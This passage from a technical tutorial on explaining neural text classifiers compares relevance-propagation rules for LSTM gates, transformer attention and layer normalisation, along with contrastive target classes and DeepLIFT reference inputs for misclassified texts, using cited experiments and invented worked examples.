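The newsgroup classifier adds up weighted inputs and passes the sums through ReLU units and max-pooling. Recurrent networks and transformers also multiply computed values by each other. The epsilon rule doesn't cover these products, because it divides relevance among the terms of a sum in proportion to their values.

Suppose a network multiplies 0.5 by 4 to get 2, and both factors depend on the text. Setting either factor to zero would make the product zero, so there is a case for crediting each with the whole result. Gradient times input does this. The gradient with respect to the first factor is 4, so that factor gets $4 \times 0.5 = 2$, and the second gets $0.5 \times 4 = 2$. Their total relevance is 4, twice the product. An LRP rule for products has to divide the 2 between the factors, and there is more than one defensible way to do so.

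### Gates and signals in an LSTM

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and carries forward a list of numbers, the hidden state, that summarises what it has read. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a widely used type, also keeps a memory cell $c_t$, which it updates at each word:

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, g_t \qquad\qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $g_t$ is the new information from the current word, which a tanh keeps between −1 and 1, and $h_t$ is the hidden state. The other three quantities are gates, which a sigmoid keeps between 0 and 1. They control how much old memory the cell keeps ($f_t$), how much new information it adds ($i_t$) and how much of the memory it passes on ($o_t$). Every product in an LSTM therefore multiplies a gate by a signal.

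Arras and colleagues (2019) compared explanations for recurrent networks and tested four ways of dividing the relevance $R_j$ of such a product between the gate $z_g$ and the signal $z_s$. The last two columns of the table show the results for an invented example with $z_g = 0.9$, $z_s = -0.6$ and $R_j = 1$.

| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives | Gate, example | Signal, example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
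| Signal takes all | $0$ | $R_j$ | 0 | 1 |
| Proportional | $\dfrac{z_g}{z_g+z_s}R_j$ | $\dfrac{z_s}{z_g+z_s}R_j$ | 3 | −2 |
| Absolute values | $\dfrac{\lvert z_g\rvert}{\lvert z_g\rvert+\lvert z_s\rvert}R_j$ | $\dfrac{\lvert z_s\rvert}{\lvert z_g\rvert+\lvert z_s\rvert}R_j$ | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Equal halves | $0.5\,R_j$ | $0.5\,R_j$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All four rules conserve relevance, so conservation is not a reason to choose one over another. The proportional rule resembles the epsilon rule, but it divides by $z_g + z_s$, which the network never computes. When the gate and the signal have opposite signs and similar sizes, this sum is close to zero and the relevance shares become very large.

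The signal-takes-all rule comes from Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*. When a gate multiplies a signal, the rule gives all of the product's relevance to the signal and none to the gate. They argue that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass. If a gate closes from 0.9 to 0.1, the product shrinks and the epsilon rule in the layer above gives it a smaller share, so less relevance reaches the signal.

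The drawback is that a word whose only effect is to open or close gates gets a relevance of zero. Arras and colleagues still found that negating words received relevance, with a sign that depended on what followed. When they explained the class "very negative", the "n't" in "don't waste your money" counted against the class, while the "n't" in a sentence about a film that isn't worth waiting for counted for it. Negation must therefore have affected the score at least partly through the signals.

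The same paper shows relevances for sentences that the LSTM misclassified. The LSTM rated the dismissive "ecks this one off your must-see list" as very positive. When the target was the true class, very negative, LRP gave "must-see list" negative relevance, which identifies the words that moved the prediction away from the correct class. Sensitivity analysis gave "must-see" a high score but no sign, so a reader could have mistaken it for evidence of a very negative review.

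### A test on addition and subtraction

The correct relevances for a film review are unknown, so in 2019 Arras and colleagues built a task where they are known. Each step of an input sequence consists of two numbers. The first number is nonzero at two random positions, where the second is zero. At all other positions, the first is zero and the second is nonzero. The network has to add the two nonzero first numbers, or subtract the later one from the earlier one, and ignore the rest. If the earlier value is 0.9 and the later one is 0.6, subtraction gives 0.3, and the relevances should be 0.9 and −0.6 at those positions and zero at all others.

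For each task, they trained 50 LSTMs with one hidden unit each on 10,000 sequences of 4 to 10 steps. The 2,500 test sequences had 13 or 14 steps, and the networks solved them almost perfectly. The table gives the correlation between each number and its relevance, in per cent, averaged over the 50 networks. The last column gives the share of all relevance that went to the two positions that mattered. Occlusion sets one input at a time to zero and records how the output changes.

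| Method | Addition, first and second number | Subtraction, first and second number | Share on the two positions, subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal takes all | 99.995 and 99.995 | 98.5 and −99.3 | 99.3 |
| LRP, proportional | 0.8 and 10.1 | 3.1 and −8.4 | 15.0 |
| LRP, absolute values | 7.0 and 12.4 | 1.2 and −23.0 | 15.1 |
| LRP, equal halves | 29.0 and 51.5 | 7.7 and −28.9 | 42.3 |
| Gradient times input | 99.96 and 99.95 | 97.9 and −98.8 | 98.3 |
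| Occlusion | 99.99 and 99.99 | 99.0 and −69.0 | 25.4 |

Any rule that gives relevance to a gate must pass it on to the gate's inputs, including the numbers that the network is supposed to ignore. The relevance must also pass through a sigmoid unit, which LRP handles badly. These two effects probably account for much of the failure of the other three rules. Signal-takes-all avoids both because it gives no relevance to gates.

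Occlusion failed on subtraction even though it measures the network's behaviour directly. Arras and colleagues suspect that the networks, which were trained only on inputs with two numbers, gave erratic outputs when one was missing. This is a reason to be cautious about any test that treats the effect of removing a word as the word's true relevance.

The arithmetic test is a minimum requirement, as its designers say. Gradient times input passes it too, although signal-takes-all did better when the same researchers deleted words from film reviews. The test also doesn't address the hardest question about gates. Earlier versions of the task used explicit markers to show which numbers to add, and Arras and colleagues removed them because it wasn't clear how much relevance a marker should receive. A negation in a sentence is rather like such a marker, since it changes what the network should do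 with another word.

### DeepLIFT with the same product rule

Shrikumar and colleagues did not design DeepLIFT for products, and in 2019 Arras and colleagues still described its extension to recurrent networks as an open question. They also pointed to *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018), which combined DeepLIFT's Rescale rule for the nonlinear units with signal-takes-all for the products. The explanations were on a par with LRP's.

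This is roughly what the mathematics implies. When the gates receive no relevance, the only nonlinear units it passes through are tanh units, and for tanh the two methods agree if the reference input is zero and there are no biases.

The product rule does affect what DeepLIFT's numbers mean. With bars for the reference values, the change in a product splits into two parts:

$$z_g z_s - \bar z_g \bar z_s = z_g\,(z_s - \bar z_s) + \bar z_s\,(z_g - \bar z_g)$$

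If the signal is zero in the reference run, the second part is zero and the signal accounts for the whole change. Otherwise, the rule attributes some of the gate's effect to the signal. Suppose the gate rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the signal from 0.2 to 0.5. The product then rises by 0.3, of which 0.24 comes from the signal and 0.06 from the gate in this breakdown, but the rule attributes all 0.3 to the signal. This can happen even when every embedding in the reference input is zero, because the LSTM's biases can still make its signals nonzero.

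### What attention and normalisation do to conservation

A transformer processes all the words of a text together. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and then repeatedly updates each token's vector with information from the others. This exchange is called attention. Each token has a query, a key and a value, three vectors that the network computes from the token's current vector. The product of token $j$'s query and token $i$'s key gives a matching score $q_{ij}$. Softmax turns the matching scores into attention weights $p_{ij}$ that add up to one, and the output for token $j$ is a weighted sum of the values:

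$$y_j = \sum_i p_{ij}\, v_i$$

Attention therefore contains two products, query times key and weight times value, with a softmax between them.

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows that gradient times input rarely preserves the total relevance through these steps. Each token affects the output through both its value and the attention weights. The relevance at the bottom equals the relevance at the top plus a term that depends on how closely the matching scores and the token vectors vary together. This term is rarely zero because the network computes the scores from those same vectors, so the explanation gives too much weight to some parts of the network and too little to others.

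The softmax is also a problem because, as with a sigmoid, part of its output doesn't come from its inputs. If all the matching scores are zero, it still gives each of the $N$ tokens a weight of $1/N$.

Layer normalisation, which transformers apply many times over, rescales a list of numbers by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Ali and colleagues show that gradient times input loses almost all the relevance at this step. The share that survives is

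$$\frac{R_{\text{inputs}}}{R_{\text{outputs}}} = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \operatorname{Var}[x]}$$

where $R_{\text{inputs}}$ and $R_{\text{outputs}}$ are the total relevances of the step's inputs and outputs, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-6}$, about a millionth of the relevance is left. The reason is that doubling all the inputs leaves the output practically unchanged. The gradient in that direction is almost zero, so the products of gradient and input nearly cancel.

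### Conservative propagation

Ali and colleagues deal with both problems by treating the troublesome quantities as constants. During the backward pass they hold the attention weights fixed, which turns attention into a linear layer with weights $p_{ij}$, and they apply the usual rule for linear layers:

$$R(v_i) = \sum_j \frac{v_i\, p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'}\, p_{i'j}}\; R(y_j)$$

The transformer rules also treat the standard deviation in layer normalisation as a constant, which leaves only the subtraction of the mean, another linear step. To implement the rules, a program stops the gradient at each of these places and then computes ordinary gradient times input.

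The rule for attention is the same as the rule for LSTMs, as Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. It treats the attention weight as the gate and the value as the signal, and assigns all the relevance to the value.

Ali and colleagues tested the rules on seven text classification datasets. In one test they replaced every token with a placeholder, then restored the tokens from the most to the least relevant and recorded the probability of the correct class as they did so. A larger area under this curve is better. The table shows the areas for film reviews from IMDB and for the shorter review sentences of SST-2.

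| Order of restoring tokens | IMDB | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.673 | 0.664 |
| Gradient times input | 0.920 | 0.847 |
| Attention rule only | 0.911 | 0.855 |
| Normalisation rule only | 0.935 | 0.907 |
| Both rules | 0.939 | 0.908 |

The two rules together did best on all seven datasets, but on these two nearly all the improvement came from the layer normalisation rule. The attention rule alone did slightly worse than plain gradient times input on IMDB. These results support the layer normalisation rule much more strongly than the attention rule, which gives attention weights no relevance.

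### AttnLRP

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, reject that decision, because it leaves out everything a token does by directing attention. They keep the treatment of layer normalisation, which they derive in a different way, and add rules for the products and the softmax. In a product, each factor gets half the relevance. For the softmax they use

$$R(q_i) = q_i\Big(R(p_i) - p_i \sum_k R(p_k)\Big)$$

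where $R(p_i)$ is the relevance that arrives at weight $p_i$. This amounts to gradient times input for that one step. The query and the key then get half each of the matching score's relevance.

For example, suppose a token attends to two words with attention scores of 1.39 and 0, which give weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the words' values are 2 and −1. The output is $1.6 - 0.2 = 1.4$, and its relevance is also 1.4.

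| | Ali and colleagues: value | AttnLRP: value | AttnLRP: weight | AttnLRP: matching score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| Second word | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.33 |

The softmax passes on only 0.33 of the 0.7 that reaches it. Achtibat and colleagues assign the rest to a hidden bias, reasoning that a softmax has a nonzero output even without any input.

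The AttnLRP paper compared the methods on IMDB reviews with LLaMA 2-7b, a language model with seven billion parameters. It measured the area between two curves, one from removing the most relevant tokens first and the other from removing the least relevant first. AttnLRP scored 2.50, the rules of Ali and colleagues 1.72, gradient times input 0.12 and a random order −0.01.

Splitting relevance into equal halves failed badly on the arithmetic task but works here, possibly because AttnLRP never sends relevance through a sigmoid gate with LRP's usual rule and uses the gradient at the softmax instead. No experiment has isolated this effect. Methods also scored better on the arithmetic task if they ignored whatever controls the flow of information, which AttnLRP is designed to capture.

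### Disagreement over the product rule

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) questions equal halves on other grounds, because the resulting relevances depend on the order of multiplication. For $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$, a network that computes $(2 \times 3) \times 4$ gives the three numbers relevances of 6, 6 and 12, but one that computes $2 \times (3 \times 4)$ gives them 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same, so it's hard to see how both sets of relevances could be faithful to it. In a simplified attention network without softmax, trained on images of digits, the relevances from two equivalent orders of multiplication had a correlation of only 0.79. In a real transformer, a softmax between the products prevents this reordering, so the demonstration applies to text classifiers only indirectly.

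You et al. also compared both sets of rules with the effect of masking one token at a time in BERT-based classifiers. On short review sentences, relevance scores from the rules of Ali et al. had a correlation of 0.52 with the masking effects, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP. On IMDB, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25. They also masked many tokens in order of relevance and measured the gap between the two removal orders. By this measure, AttnLRP was slightly ahead on the short sentences (0.83 against 0.79) and behind on IMDB (6.36 against 6.75).

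A method can be faithful and still correlate poorly with single-token effects, since masking a word has no effect when another word suffices for the prediction. Masked texts can also be unlike anything the classifier saw in training, as You and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, AttnLRP had a clear lead with LLaMA 2 on IMDB but not with BERT on reviews from the same dataset.

The choice of model seems to matter more generally. In 2025 Arras and colleagues tested whether the methods could find the subject that determines whether a verb is singular or plural. With the smaller of two Llama 3.2 models, AttnLRP placed the subject among the two most relevant tokens in 88 per cent of cases, against 69 per cent for the rules of Ali and colleagues. With the smaller of two GPT-2 models, AttnLRP did so in 71 per cent of cases and the rules of Ali and colleagues in 74 per cent. Arras and colleagues could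 not explain this reversal, since the models have mostly similar components. Anyone explaining a transformer classifier would therefore do well to test both sets of rules on that classifier. Arras and colleagues also show that AttnLRP, too, needs only a modified gradient computation, and they suggest a way to check the code. With all biases set to zero, the relevances under the rules of Ali and colleagues should add up exactly to the score.

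Ali and colleagues' attention rule could in principle be combined with DeepLIFT, as the signal-takes-all rule was in LSTMs. But none of these transformer studies includes DeepLIFT in its main comparisons, so they offer no direct evidence about how well it explains transformer classifiers.

### Relevance for word positions

Attention by itself does not account for word order, so transformers add information about each token's position. Some add a position vector to the token's embedding before the first layer. Others, including the LLaMA models, rotate the queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on the position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier methods lose the relevance that belongs to this positional information.

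For position vectors, their rule is the epsilon rule for a sum:

$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \epsilon}\; R(z_i)$$

Here $E_i$ is a number from the embedding, $P_i$ is the matching number from the position vector, and $z_i$ is their sum. If $E_i = 3$, $P_i = 1$ and $z_i$ has a relevance of 2, the embedding gets 1.5 and the position gets 0.5. When positions are encoded as rotations, the position in each layer gets half the relevance of the rotated query plus half that of the rotated key. The rest of the calculation follows AttnLRP.

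With LLaMA 2-7b trained on IMDB, the new rules raised the area under the curve for restoring tokens from AttnLRP's 0.779 to 0.796. The squared error between the scores for the altered and the original text fell by 14.5 per cent, from 7.629 to 6.521. For the much smaller Tiny-LLaMA, Bakish and colleagues report a 51.41 per cent improvement in this error, but that figure matches the variant that uses positional relevance alone. The full method reduced the error by 39 per cent, from 8.065 to 4.915. When they removed tokens instead of restoring them, the full method's error was slightly higher than AttnLRP's, at 4.082 against 4.030.

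The last step of the method is a bigger concern for studying errors. Bakish and colleagues compute a token's final relevance by adding up only the positive parts, so no token can count as evidence against a class, and the totals no longer add up to the class score. A user who wants to know which words counted against a wrong prediction would have to keep the negative parts, and the published results don't show how well the method works in that form. In an ablation on IMDB, dropping the step that collects positive relevance separately from each layer lowered the area from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779.

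Researchers continue to build on these rules. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the individual operations that a neural network library records for computing gradients, aiming to cover any architecture. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies AttnLRP's approach to forecasting transformers, and averages the magnitude of each input's relevance to estimate how strongly the forecast depends on it. This method also discards the sign of the relevance, and it isn't applied to text.

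### Correct and incorrect predictions

None of the transformer papers separates correct from incorrect predictions in its main results on text classification. Ali and colleagues follow the probability of the correct class and report one average per dataset. Achtibat and colleagues, Bakish and colleagues, and You and colleagues give a single figure for each combination of method and dataset. When Achtibat and colleagues tested whether relevance fell on the answer to a question, they included only questions the model had answered correctly. Arras and colleagues also used only correct predictions in their verb experiment.

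An average over all texts can improve even when a method gets worse at explaining the classifier's errors. If a classifier is right on 90 per cent of texts, and a new rule improves some measure by 0.02 on those texts but worsens it by 0.1 on the rest, the average still improves by 0.008. The published gains for transformers therefore don't show whether the newer rules explain mistakes any better than the older ones.

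In their 2019 study of LSTMs, Arras and colleagues report word-deletion results separately for sentences that the network classified correctly and sentences that it misclassified. The misclassified group was large, because the network assigned only 46.3 per cent of full sentences to the correct one of the five classes.

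## Which class score to explain when the prediction is wrong

A misclassified text has two candidate target classes, the predicted one and the true one. Relevances for the predicted class help explain why the classifier chose it, while relevances for the true class help explain what kept the classifier from choosing correctly. A third option is to explain the difference between the two scores, to see why the predicted class scored higher than the true one.

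For an unlabelled text, only the predicted class is available. The other two targets suit a developer reviewing known errors in a test set.

### One error, three targets

The invented two-filter network gave "never fails engage", which is praise, a score of 2.5 for negative and 1 for positive. In the positive score, the feature triggered by "fails" has a weight of −1 and the one triggered by "engage" has a weight of 2. Multiplying each weight by the feature's value gives a contribution of $-1 \times 2 = -2$ from "fails" and $2 \times 1.5 = 3$ from "engage".

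| Word | Negative (predicted) | Positive (true) | Negative minus positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| fails | +4 | −2 | +6 |
| engage | −1.5 | +3 | −4.5 |
| Total | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The relevances for the negative class identify "fails" as the evidence behind the mistake, but they understate the role of "engage". They include the 1.5 points it takes from the negative score but not the three points it adds to the positive score. In the negative class alone, "fails" outweighs "engage" by almost three to one. In the difference between the scores, the ratio is 6 to 4.5, so the decision was much closer than the negative-class relevances suggest.

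The relevances for the positive class, which is the correct one, show that "engage" raised its score and "fails" lowered it. But they add up to a positive number, and they don't explain why the network chose the negative class, whose score was even higher.

The difference adds up to the margin of 1.5, and with two classes the margin alone determines the probability:

$$p_{\text{neg}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.5}} = 0.82$$

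The difference doesn't show which score a word affected. "Fails" gets 6 because it adds 4 to the negative score and subtracts 2 from the positive one, but a word that added 6 to the negative score and didn't change the positive one would also get 6. A developer who wants to know whether the network has learned something wrong about negative reviews or about positive ones still needs the separate columns.

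"Never" gets zero in all three, so no choice of target will reveal that the network should have used it.

The third column takes no extra work once the other two have been computed. Both LRP and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule pass relevance down in proportions that depend only on the forward pass, so explaining the difference between two class scores gives the same result as subtracting one score's explanation from the other's. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) proves this for linear back-propagation rules in general.

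### Words that raise every score

Explaining a single class score can also rank words in an order that has little to do with the decision. Wang and Wang show this for linear classifiers by increasing a feature's weight by the same amount for every class. This raises all the scores equally, so softmax cancels the increase and every prediction stays the same, but the feature's relevance changes.

The last layer of the three-word example is linear, so the argument applies to it directly. Add 4 to the weight of the second feature in both scores:

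$$s_{\text{neg}} = 2h_1 + 3h_2 = 8.5 \qquad\qquad s_{\text{pos}} = -h_1 + 6h_2 = 7$$

The margin is still 1.5, and the new network gives the same probabilities as the old one for any text. But the relevance of "engage" for the negative class has gone from −1.5 to +4.5, so the word that was the strongest evidence against that class is now the strongest evidence for it, ahead of "fails" at +4. Explaining the difference between the scores still gives +6 for "fails" and −4.5 for "engage".

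The +4.5 is correct because "engage" adds 4.5 points to the new negative score, but it adds twice as many to the positive score. Relevance for one class accurately describes what contributes to that class's score. It becomes misleading only when read as an explanation of why the classifier chose one class over another.

With two classes, training usually limits how much a word can raise both scores at once. Each training step changes the last layer's weights for the two classes by equal and opposite amounts, because raising one probability lowers the other by the same amount. If the weights start out small, they end up nearly opposite, and each class score is about plus or minus half the difference between the two scores. Explaining a class's score therefore ranks the words almost the same way as explaining its difference from the other score. Three or more classes lack this symmetry, and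 a word like "patients" can raise the scores of several medical occupations at once.

### Explaining the probability

The probability already takes every class into account, so it might seem the natural thing to explain. Its gradient with respect to the class scores is

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial s_t} = p_t(1-p_t) \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial p_t}{\partial s_k} = -p_t\,p_k \quad\text{for } k \neq t$$

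where $t$ is the target class. Gradient times input therefore gives a word the following relevance for the probability, where $R^{(k)}$ is its relevance for the score of class $k$:

$$p_t(1-p_t)\Big(R^{(t)} - \sum_{k\neq t}\alpha_k\, R^{(k)}\Big) \qquad\text{with}\quad \alpha_k = \frac{p_k}{1-p_t}$$

Wang and Wang call the part in brackets the weighted contrast. It subtracts the word's relevance for each rival class, giving more weight to more probable rivals.

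With two classes, the bracket is the difference between the scores. In the example the factor in front is $0.82 \times 0.18 = 0.15$, so "fails" gets 0.89 and "engage" gets −0.67. These numbers add up to 0.22, which is not the probability of either class. The factor also shrinks as the classifier becomes more certain. With a margin of 10 it is about 0.00005, so every word appears irrelevant even though the classifier is almost sure of its prediction. Leaving the factor out avoids this problem and keeps the ranking of the words.

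With more than two classes, the explanation depends on which rival class is chosen. Suppose that in the newsgroup post with scores of 4 for space, 3 for medicine and 0 for graphics, the word "radiation" has relevances of 2, 2 and −2 for these classes.

| What to explain | Calculation | Relevance of "radiation" |
|---|---|---|
| Space alone | 2 | 2 |
| Space against the average of the other classes | 2 − (2 − 2)/2 | 2 |
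| Space against the runner-up, medicine | 2 − 2 | 0 |
| Space against all others, weighted | 2 − (0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 2) | 0.2 |
| Space against graphics | 2 + 2 | 4 |

Unlike the average, the weighted contrast reflects that medicine was the only serious competitor to space and that "radiation" did nothing to separate the two. But if the post really belongs to the graphics newsgroup, the developer wants to know why space beat graphics. The weighted contrast mostly explains why space beat medicine, because it gives graphics only 5 per cent of the weight. Only the last row shows that "radiation" did a lot to keep the post out of graphics. For a known error, it's therefore better to use the true class as the rival than to choose a rival by probability.

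*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) makes the same point about rival classes with a short biography of a dentist. It contrasts "dentist" first with "accountant" and then with "surgeon". The title "Dr." could help explain why the person is a dentist rather than an accountant, but hardly why the person is a dentist rather than a surgeon.

### Contrastive versions of LRP

The first contrastive version of LRP came from image classification. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) applied LRP to the same photographs for several target classes and got almost identical heatmaps. In a picture of a zebra and an elephant, LRP highlighted both animals whichever was the target. Gu et al. attribute this to the ReLU activations and max-pooling selections, which are the same for every class and largely determine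 which inputs can receive relevance.

This finding doesn't carry over directly to text. Gu and colleagues used the positive-weights rule in all but the first layer, so pixels could rarely count against a class the way words can under the epsilon rule. In the three-word example, the same two words receive relevance for both classes, but with opposite signs. When Arras and colleagues explained the post about space for several newsgroups, "ride" had strongly negative relevance for every target except the motorcycle newsgroup.

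To separate the classes, Gu and colleagues use a contrastive version of LRP. It starts with the target's score as positive relevance, spreads an equal amount of negative relevance evenly over all the other classes, and keeps only the inputs whose final relevance is positive. They then covered the most relevant patch of each image and measured how far the true class's output fell. In AlexNet, an older image network, the drop was 0.162 with plain LRP and 0.209 with the contrastive version. In the deeper VGG16, it was 0.371 and 0.384. However, the largest drop in VGG16, 0.448, came from guided backpropagation, a gradient method whose heatmaps they describe as not class-discriminative, so the test evidently measures something other than how well a method separates classes.

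In *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019) object to spreading the penalty evenly across rival classes. They construct a small network in which two irrelevant rivals cancel the relevance of the input that mattered, so that the relevance ends up on another input. Their version starts from the softmax gradients, which penalises the most probable rivals most. They report that it located objects in ImageNet photographs better than plain LRP and the even penalty did, but performed poorly when the object filled the image or was only a small part of it.

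Anyone using these recipes on text with the epsilon rule should choose the starting values carefully. In the three-word example, the even penalty starts with +2.5 for the negative class and −2.5 for the positive one. The rule divides by each class's own score, so the −2.5 contributes +5 to "fails" and −7.5 to "engage", bringing their totals to +9 and −9. If the positive score had been close to zero, these contributions would have been very large. Starting from softmax gradients causes the same problem. The division cancels only when each class starts with its own score multiplied by its weight in the contrast. Subtracting one ordinary explanation from another does this automatically.

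Both recipes also discard negative relevance at the end, so the explanation of an error omits "engage", the word that should have led the classifier to the right answer.

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) independently tested weighted contrast, again on images, in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. They repeated the main experiments on photographs of birds, using those in which the second most probable species had a probability above 10 per cent. They blurred everything except the areas that counted in favour of a given species and recorded its share of the top two species' combined probability. One of the methods was gradient times input at an internal layer, which Wang and Wang equate with LRP down to that layer. With this method and the second species as the target, its share rose from 0.29 to 0.56 with the plain explanation and to 0.74 with the contrastive one.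 For the top species, the plain explanation lowered the share from 0.71 to 0.70, while the contrastive one raised it to 0.79.

These results favour contrast partly because the test measures the balance between two classes, which the plain explanation doesn't describe. Eriksson and colleagues also reproduced another experiment, in which they nudged pixels in the direction of the explanation. The plain version mainly raised the class score, while the weighted contrast raised the probability and the accuracy, so each version correctly identified how to raise the quantity it explains. They couldn't reproduce the appearance of the original heatmaps, and they found an error in a published equation. They suggest using the weighted contrast to debug misclassified images and give an example in which it highlighted patches of background, but they didn't test how well this works.

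### How much contrast changes for text

*Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) compared plain and contrastive LRP on text classifiers built from three families of transformers, each in three sizes. Its contrastive version explains the difference between the predicted class's score and a rival class's score. On two sentiment datasets, the plain and contrastive relevances correlated above 0.99, as the argument about opposite weights predicts. They differed more when there were more classes. The table gives the range of rank correlations across the three model sizes, where 1 means the same ranking.

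| Dataset | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, 5 medical occupations | 0.88–0.93 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.38–0.62 |
| Encyclopedia articles, 8 animal classes | 0.97–0.99 | 0.70–0.86 | 0.54–0.79 |

For RoBERTa, the choice makes little difference on average. T5's explanations change most, perhaps because it classifies by generating the name of the class and so selects from a whole vocabulary. In one nurse's biography, the top word was "worked" under plain LRP, which fits any occupation, and "abortion" under contrastive LRP. Eberle and colleagues picked this example by hand.

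The averages may understate how much the choice of class score matters for errors. Plain and contrastive explanations were more alike when the classifier was more certain, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.73 between certainty and similarity for RoBERTa. If a classifier makes most of its mistakes when two classes are close, the two kinds of explanation would differ most on those texts. This is an inference, because Eberle and colleagues did not report results for errors separately.

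A language model that predicts the next word is also a classifier, with tens of thousands of classes. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example of GPT-2 continuing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Plain gradient times input typically gives the most relevance to the word just before the prediction, here "from". This helps explain why a verb ending in "-ing" follows, but not why that verb is "barking". Explaining the choice of "barking" over "crying" highlights "dog", and explaining the choice of "barking" over "walking" highlights "stop".

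They tested the idea on sentence pairs where grammar determines the right word, such as "themselves" instead of "herself" after "many teenagers". Contrastive relevances generally ranked the word that determines the choice higher than plain relevances did, especially when it was far from the predicted word. The test assumes that the models follow the grammatical cue, so it is weaker evidence about cases where they get the grammar wrong.

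Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had given a higher probability, and reported the results separately for correct and incorrect outputs. Random guesses would be right half the time.

| Explanation shown | GPT-2 correct | GPT-2 incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 48.3% |
| Gradient times input, plain | 78.3% | 49.8% |
| Gradient times input, contrastive | 79.0% | 52.3% |
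| Erasing one word at a time, plain | 79.0% | 47.3% |
| Erasing one word at a time, contrastive | 77.0% | 52.3% |

Contrastive explanations improved people's accuracy more when GPT-2 was wrong than when it was right, but accuracy on the errors rose only from just below chance to just above it. Each percentage is based on about 400 guesses, so a difference of two points from 50 per cent could easily be luck. The results therefore don't show that people could work out what GPT-2 had done when it was wrong. Over all outputs, contrastive explanations improved accuracy by a small amount that Yin and Neubig report as statistically significant.

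### The recommended target and the tested one

For single texts, Arras and colleagues (2019) recommend explaining the score of the predicted class. They found LRP more helpful that way when they examined misclassified film reviews, and they consider this intuitive because the model is most confident about that class. They judged this from examples and did not measure it. In 2017, Arras and colleagues had used the true class for the same kind of heatmap and also found the results informative. "Fails" in "it never fails to engage us" counted against the true class in the 2017 heatmap and for the predicted class in the 2019 one, so the two studies agree on the word's effect.

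Arras and colleagues used the true class in all their word-deletion tests, on newsgroup posts in 2016 and film reviews in 2019. For a misclassified text, they removed the words with the lowest relevance for the true class and checked whether the classifier then got it right. This is a sensible way to test whether relevance scores identify the words that kept the classifier from the right class, but it doesn't test whether they identify the words that led it to the wrong one. A test of the recommended target, the predicted class, would remove the words with the highest relevance for that class and record whether the classifier changed its prediction.

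The 2019 results also suggest that one class's score alone is a poor guide to errors. Occlusion can measure a word's effect on either the true class's score or its probability. The two versions did almost equally well on correctly classified sentences, but on misclassified ones the score version recovered only half as much accuracy as the probability version. Arras and colleagues attribute this to the score not being normalised by the other classes. LRP, which they also applied to the true class's score alone, also recovered about half as much, so part of its shortfall on errors may come from the choice of target instead of the propagation rules. A simple way to test this would be to subtract the predicted class's relevances from the true class's before ranking the words.

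## Choosing the reference input

Besides a target class, DeepLIFT needs a reference input. It distributes the difference between the class scores for the text and the reference across the input, so a different reference gives different relevances for the same text. Shrikumar and colleagues call this choice critical and suggest asking what one wants to measure differences against. For images of handwritten digits, they used an input of all zeros because the background is zero. Text has no obvious background, and researchers have tried several substitutes.

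### One text, three references

In the three-word example, the network misclassified "never fails engage" as negative with a score of 2.5. So far the reference has been zero at every position. The table shows DeepLIFT's relevances for the negative class with that reference and two others. As in the words' embeddings, the first number of each reference can be read as harshness and the second as warmth.

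| Reference at every position | Its negative and positive scores | never | fails | engage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0 | +4 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 | +2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| (0, 2) | −2 and 4 | 0 | +4 | +0.5 | 4.5 |

With (1, 1) as the reference, "fails" exceeds it by only 1 in harshness, which adds $2 \times 1 = 2$ points to the negative score. "Engage" exceeds the reference by 0.5 in warmth, which subtracts 0.5 points. Each total is 2.5 minus the reference's negative score.

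The reference (0, 2) represents a text made up of very warm words. "Engage" has a warmth of 1.5, so its relevance is $-1 \times (1.5 - 2) = +0.5$, and it now counts as evidence for the negative class instead of against it. The arithmetic is correct, because replacing a very warm word with "engage" does raise the negative score. But "engage" is the word that should have led the network to the right answer, and a developer looking for such words would miss it.

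### The zero point in LRP

LRP divides up the class score itself, so the user doesn't choose a reference, but it still measures each embedding value from zero. In a ReLU network, LRP with the epsilon rule and separate biases equals gradient times input, and Shrikumar and colleagues point out that gradient times input implicitly uses a reference of all zeros. Gradient times input takes the slope of the class score at the actual text and extends it in a straight line back to zero. DeepLIFT with a zero reference instead runs the network on the zeros to compute the score there.

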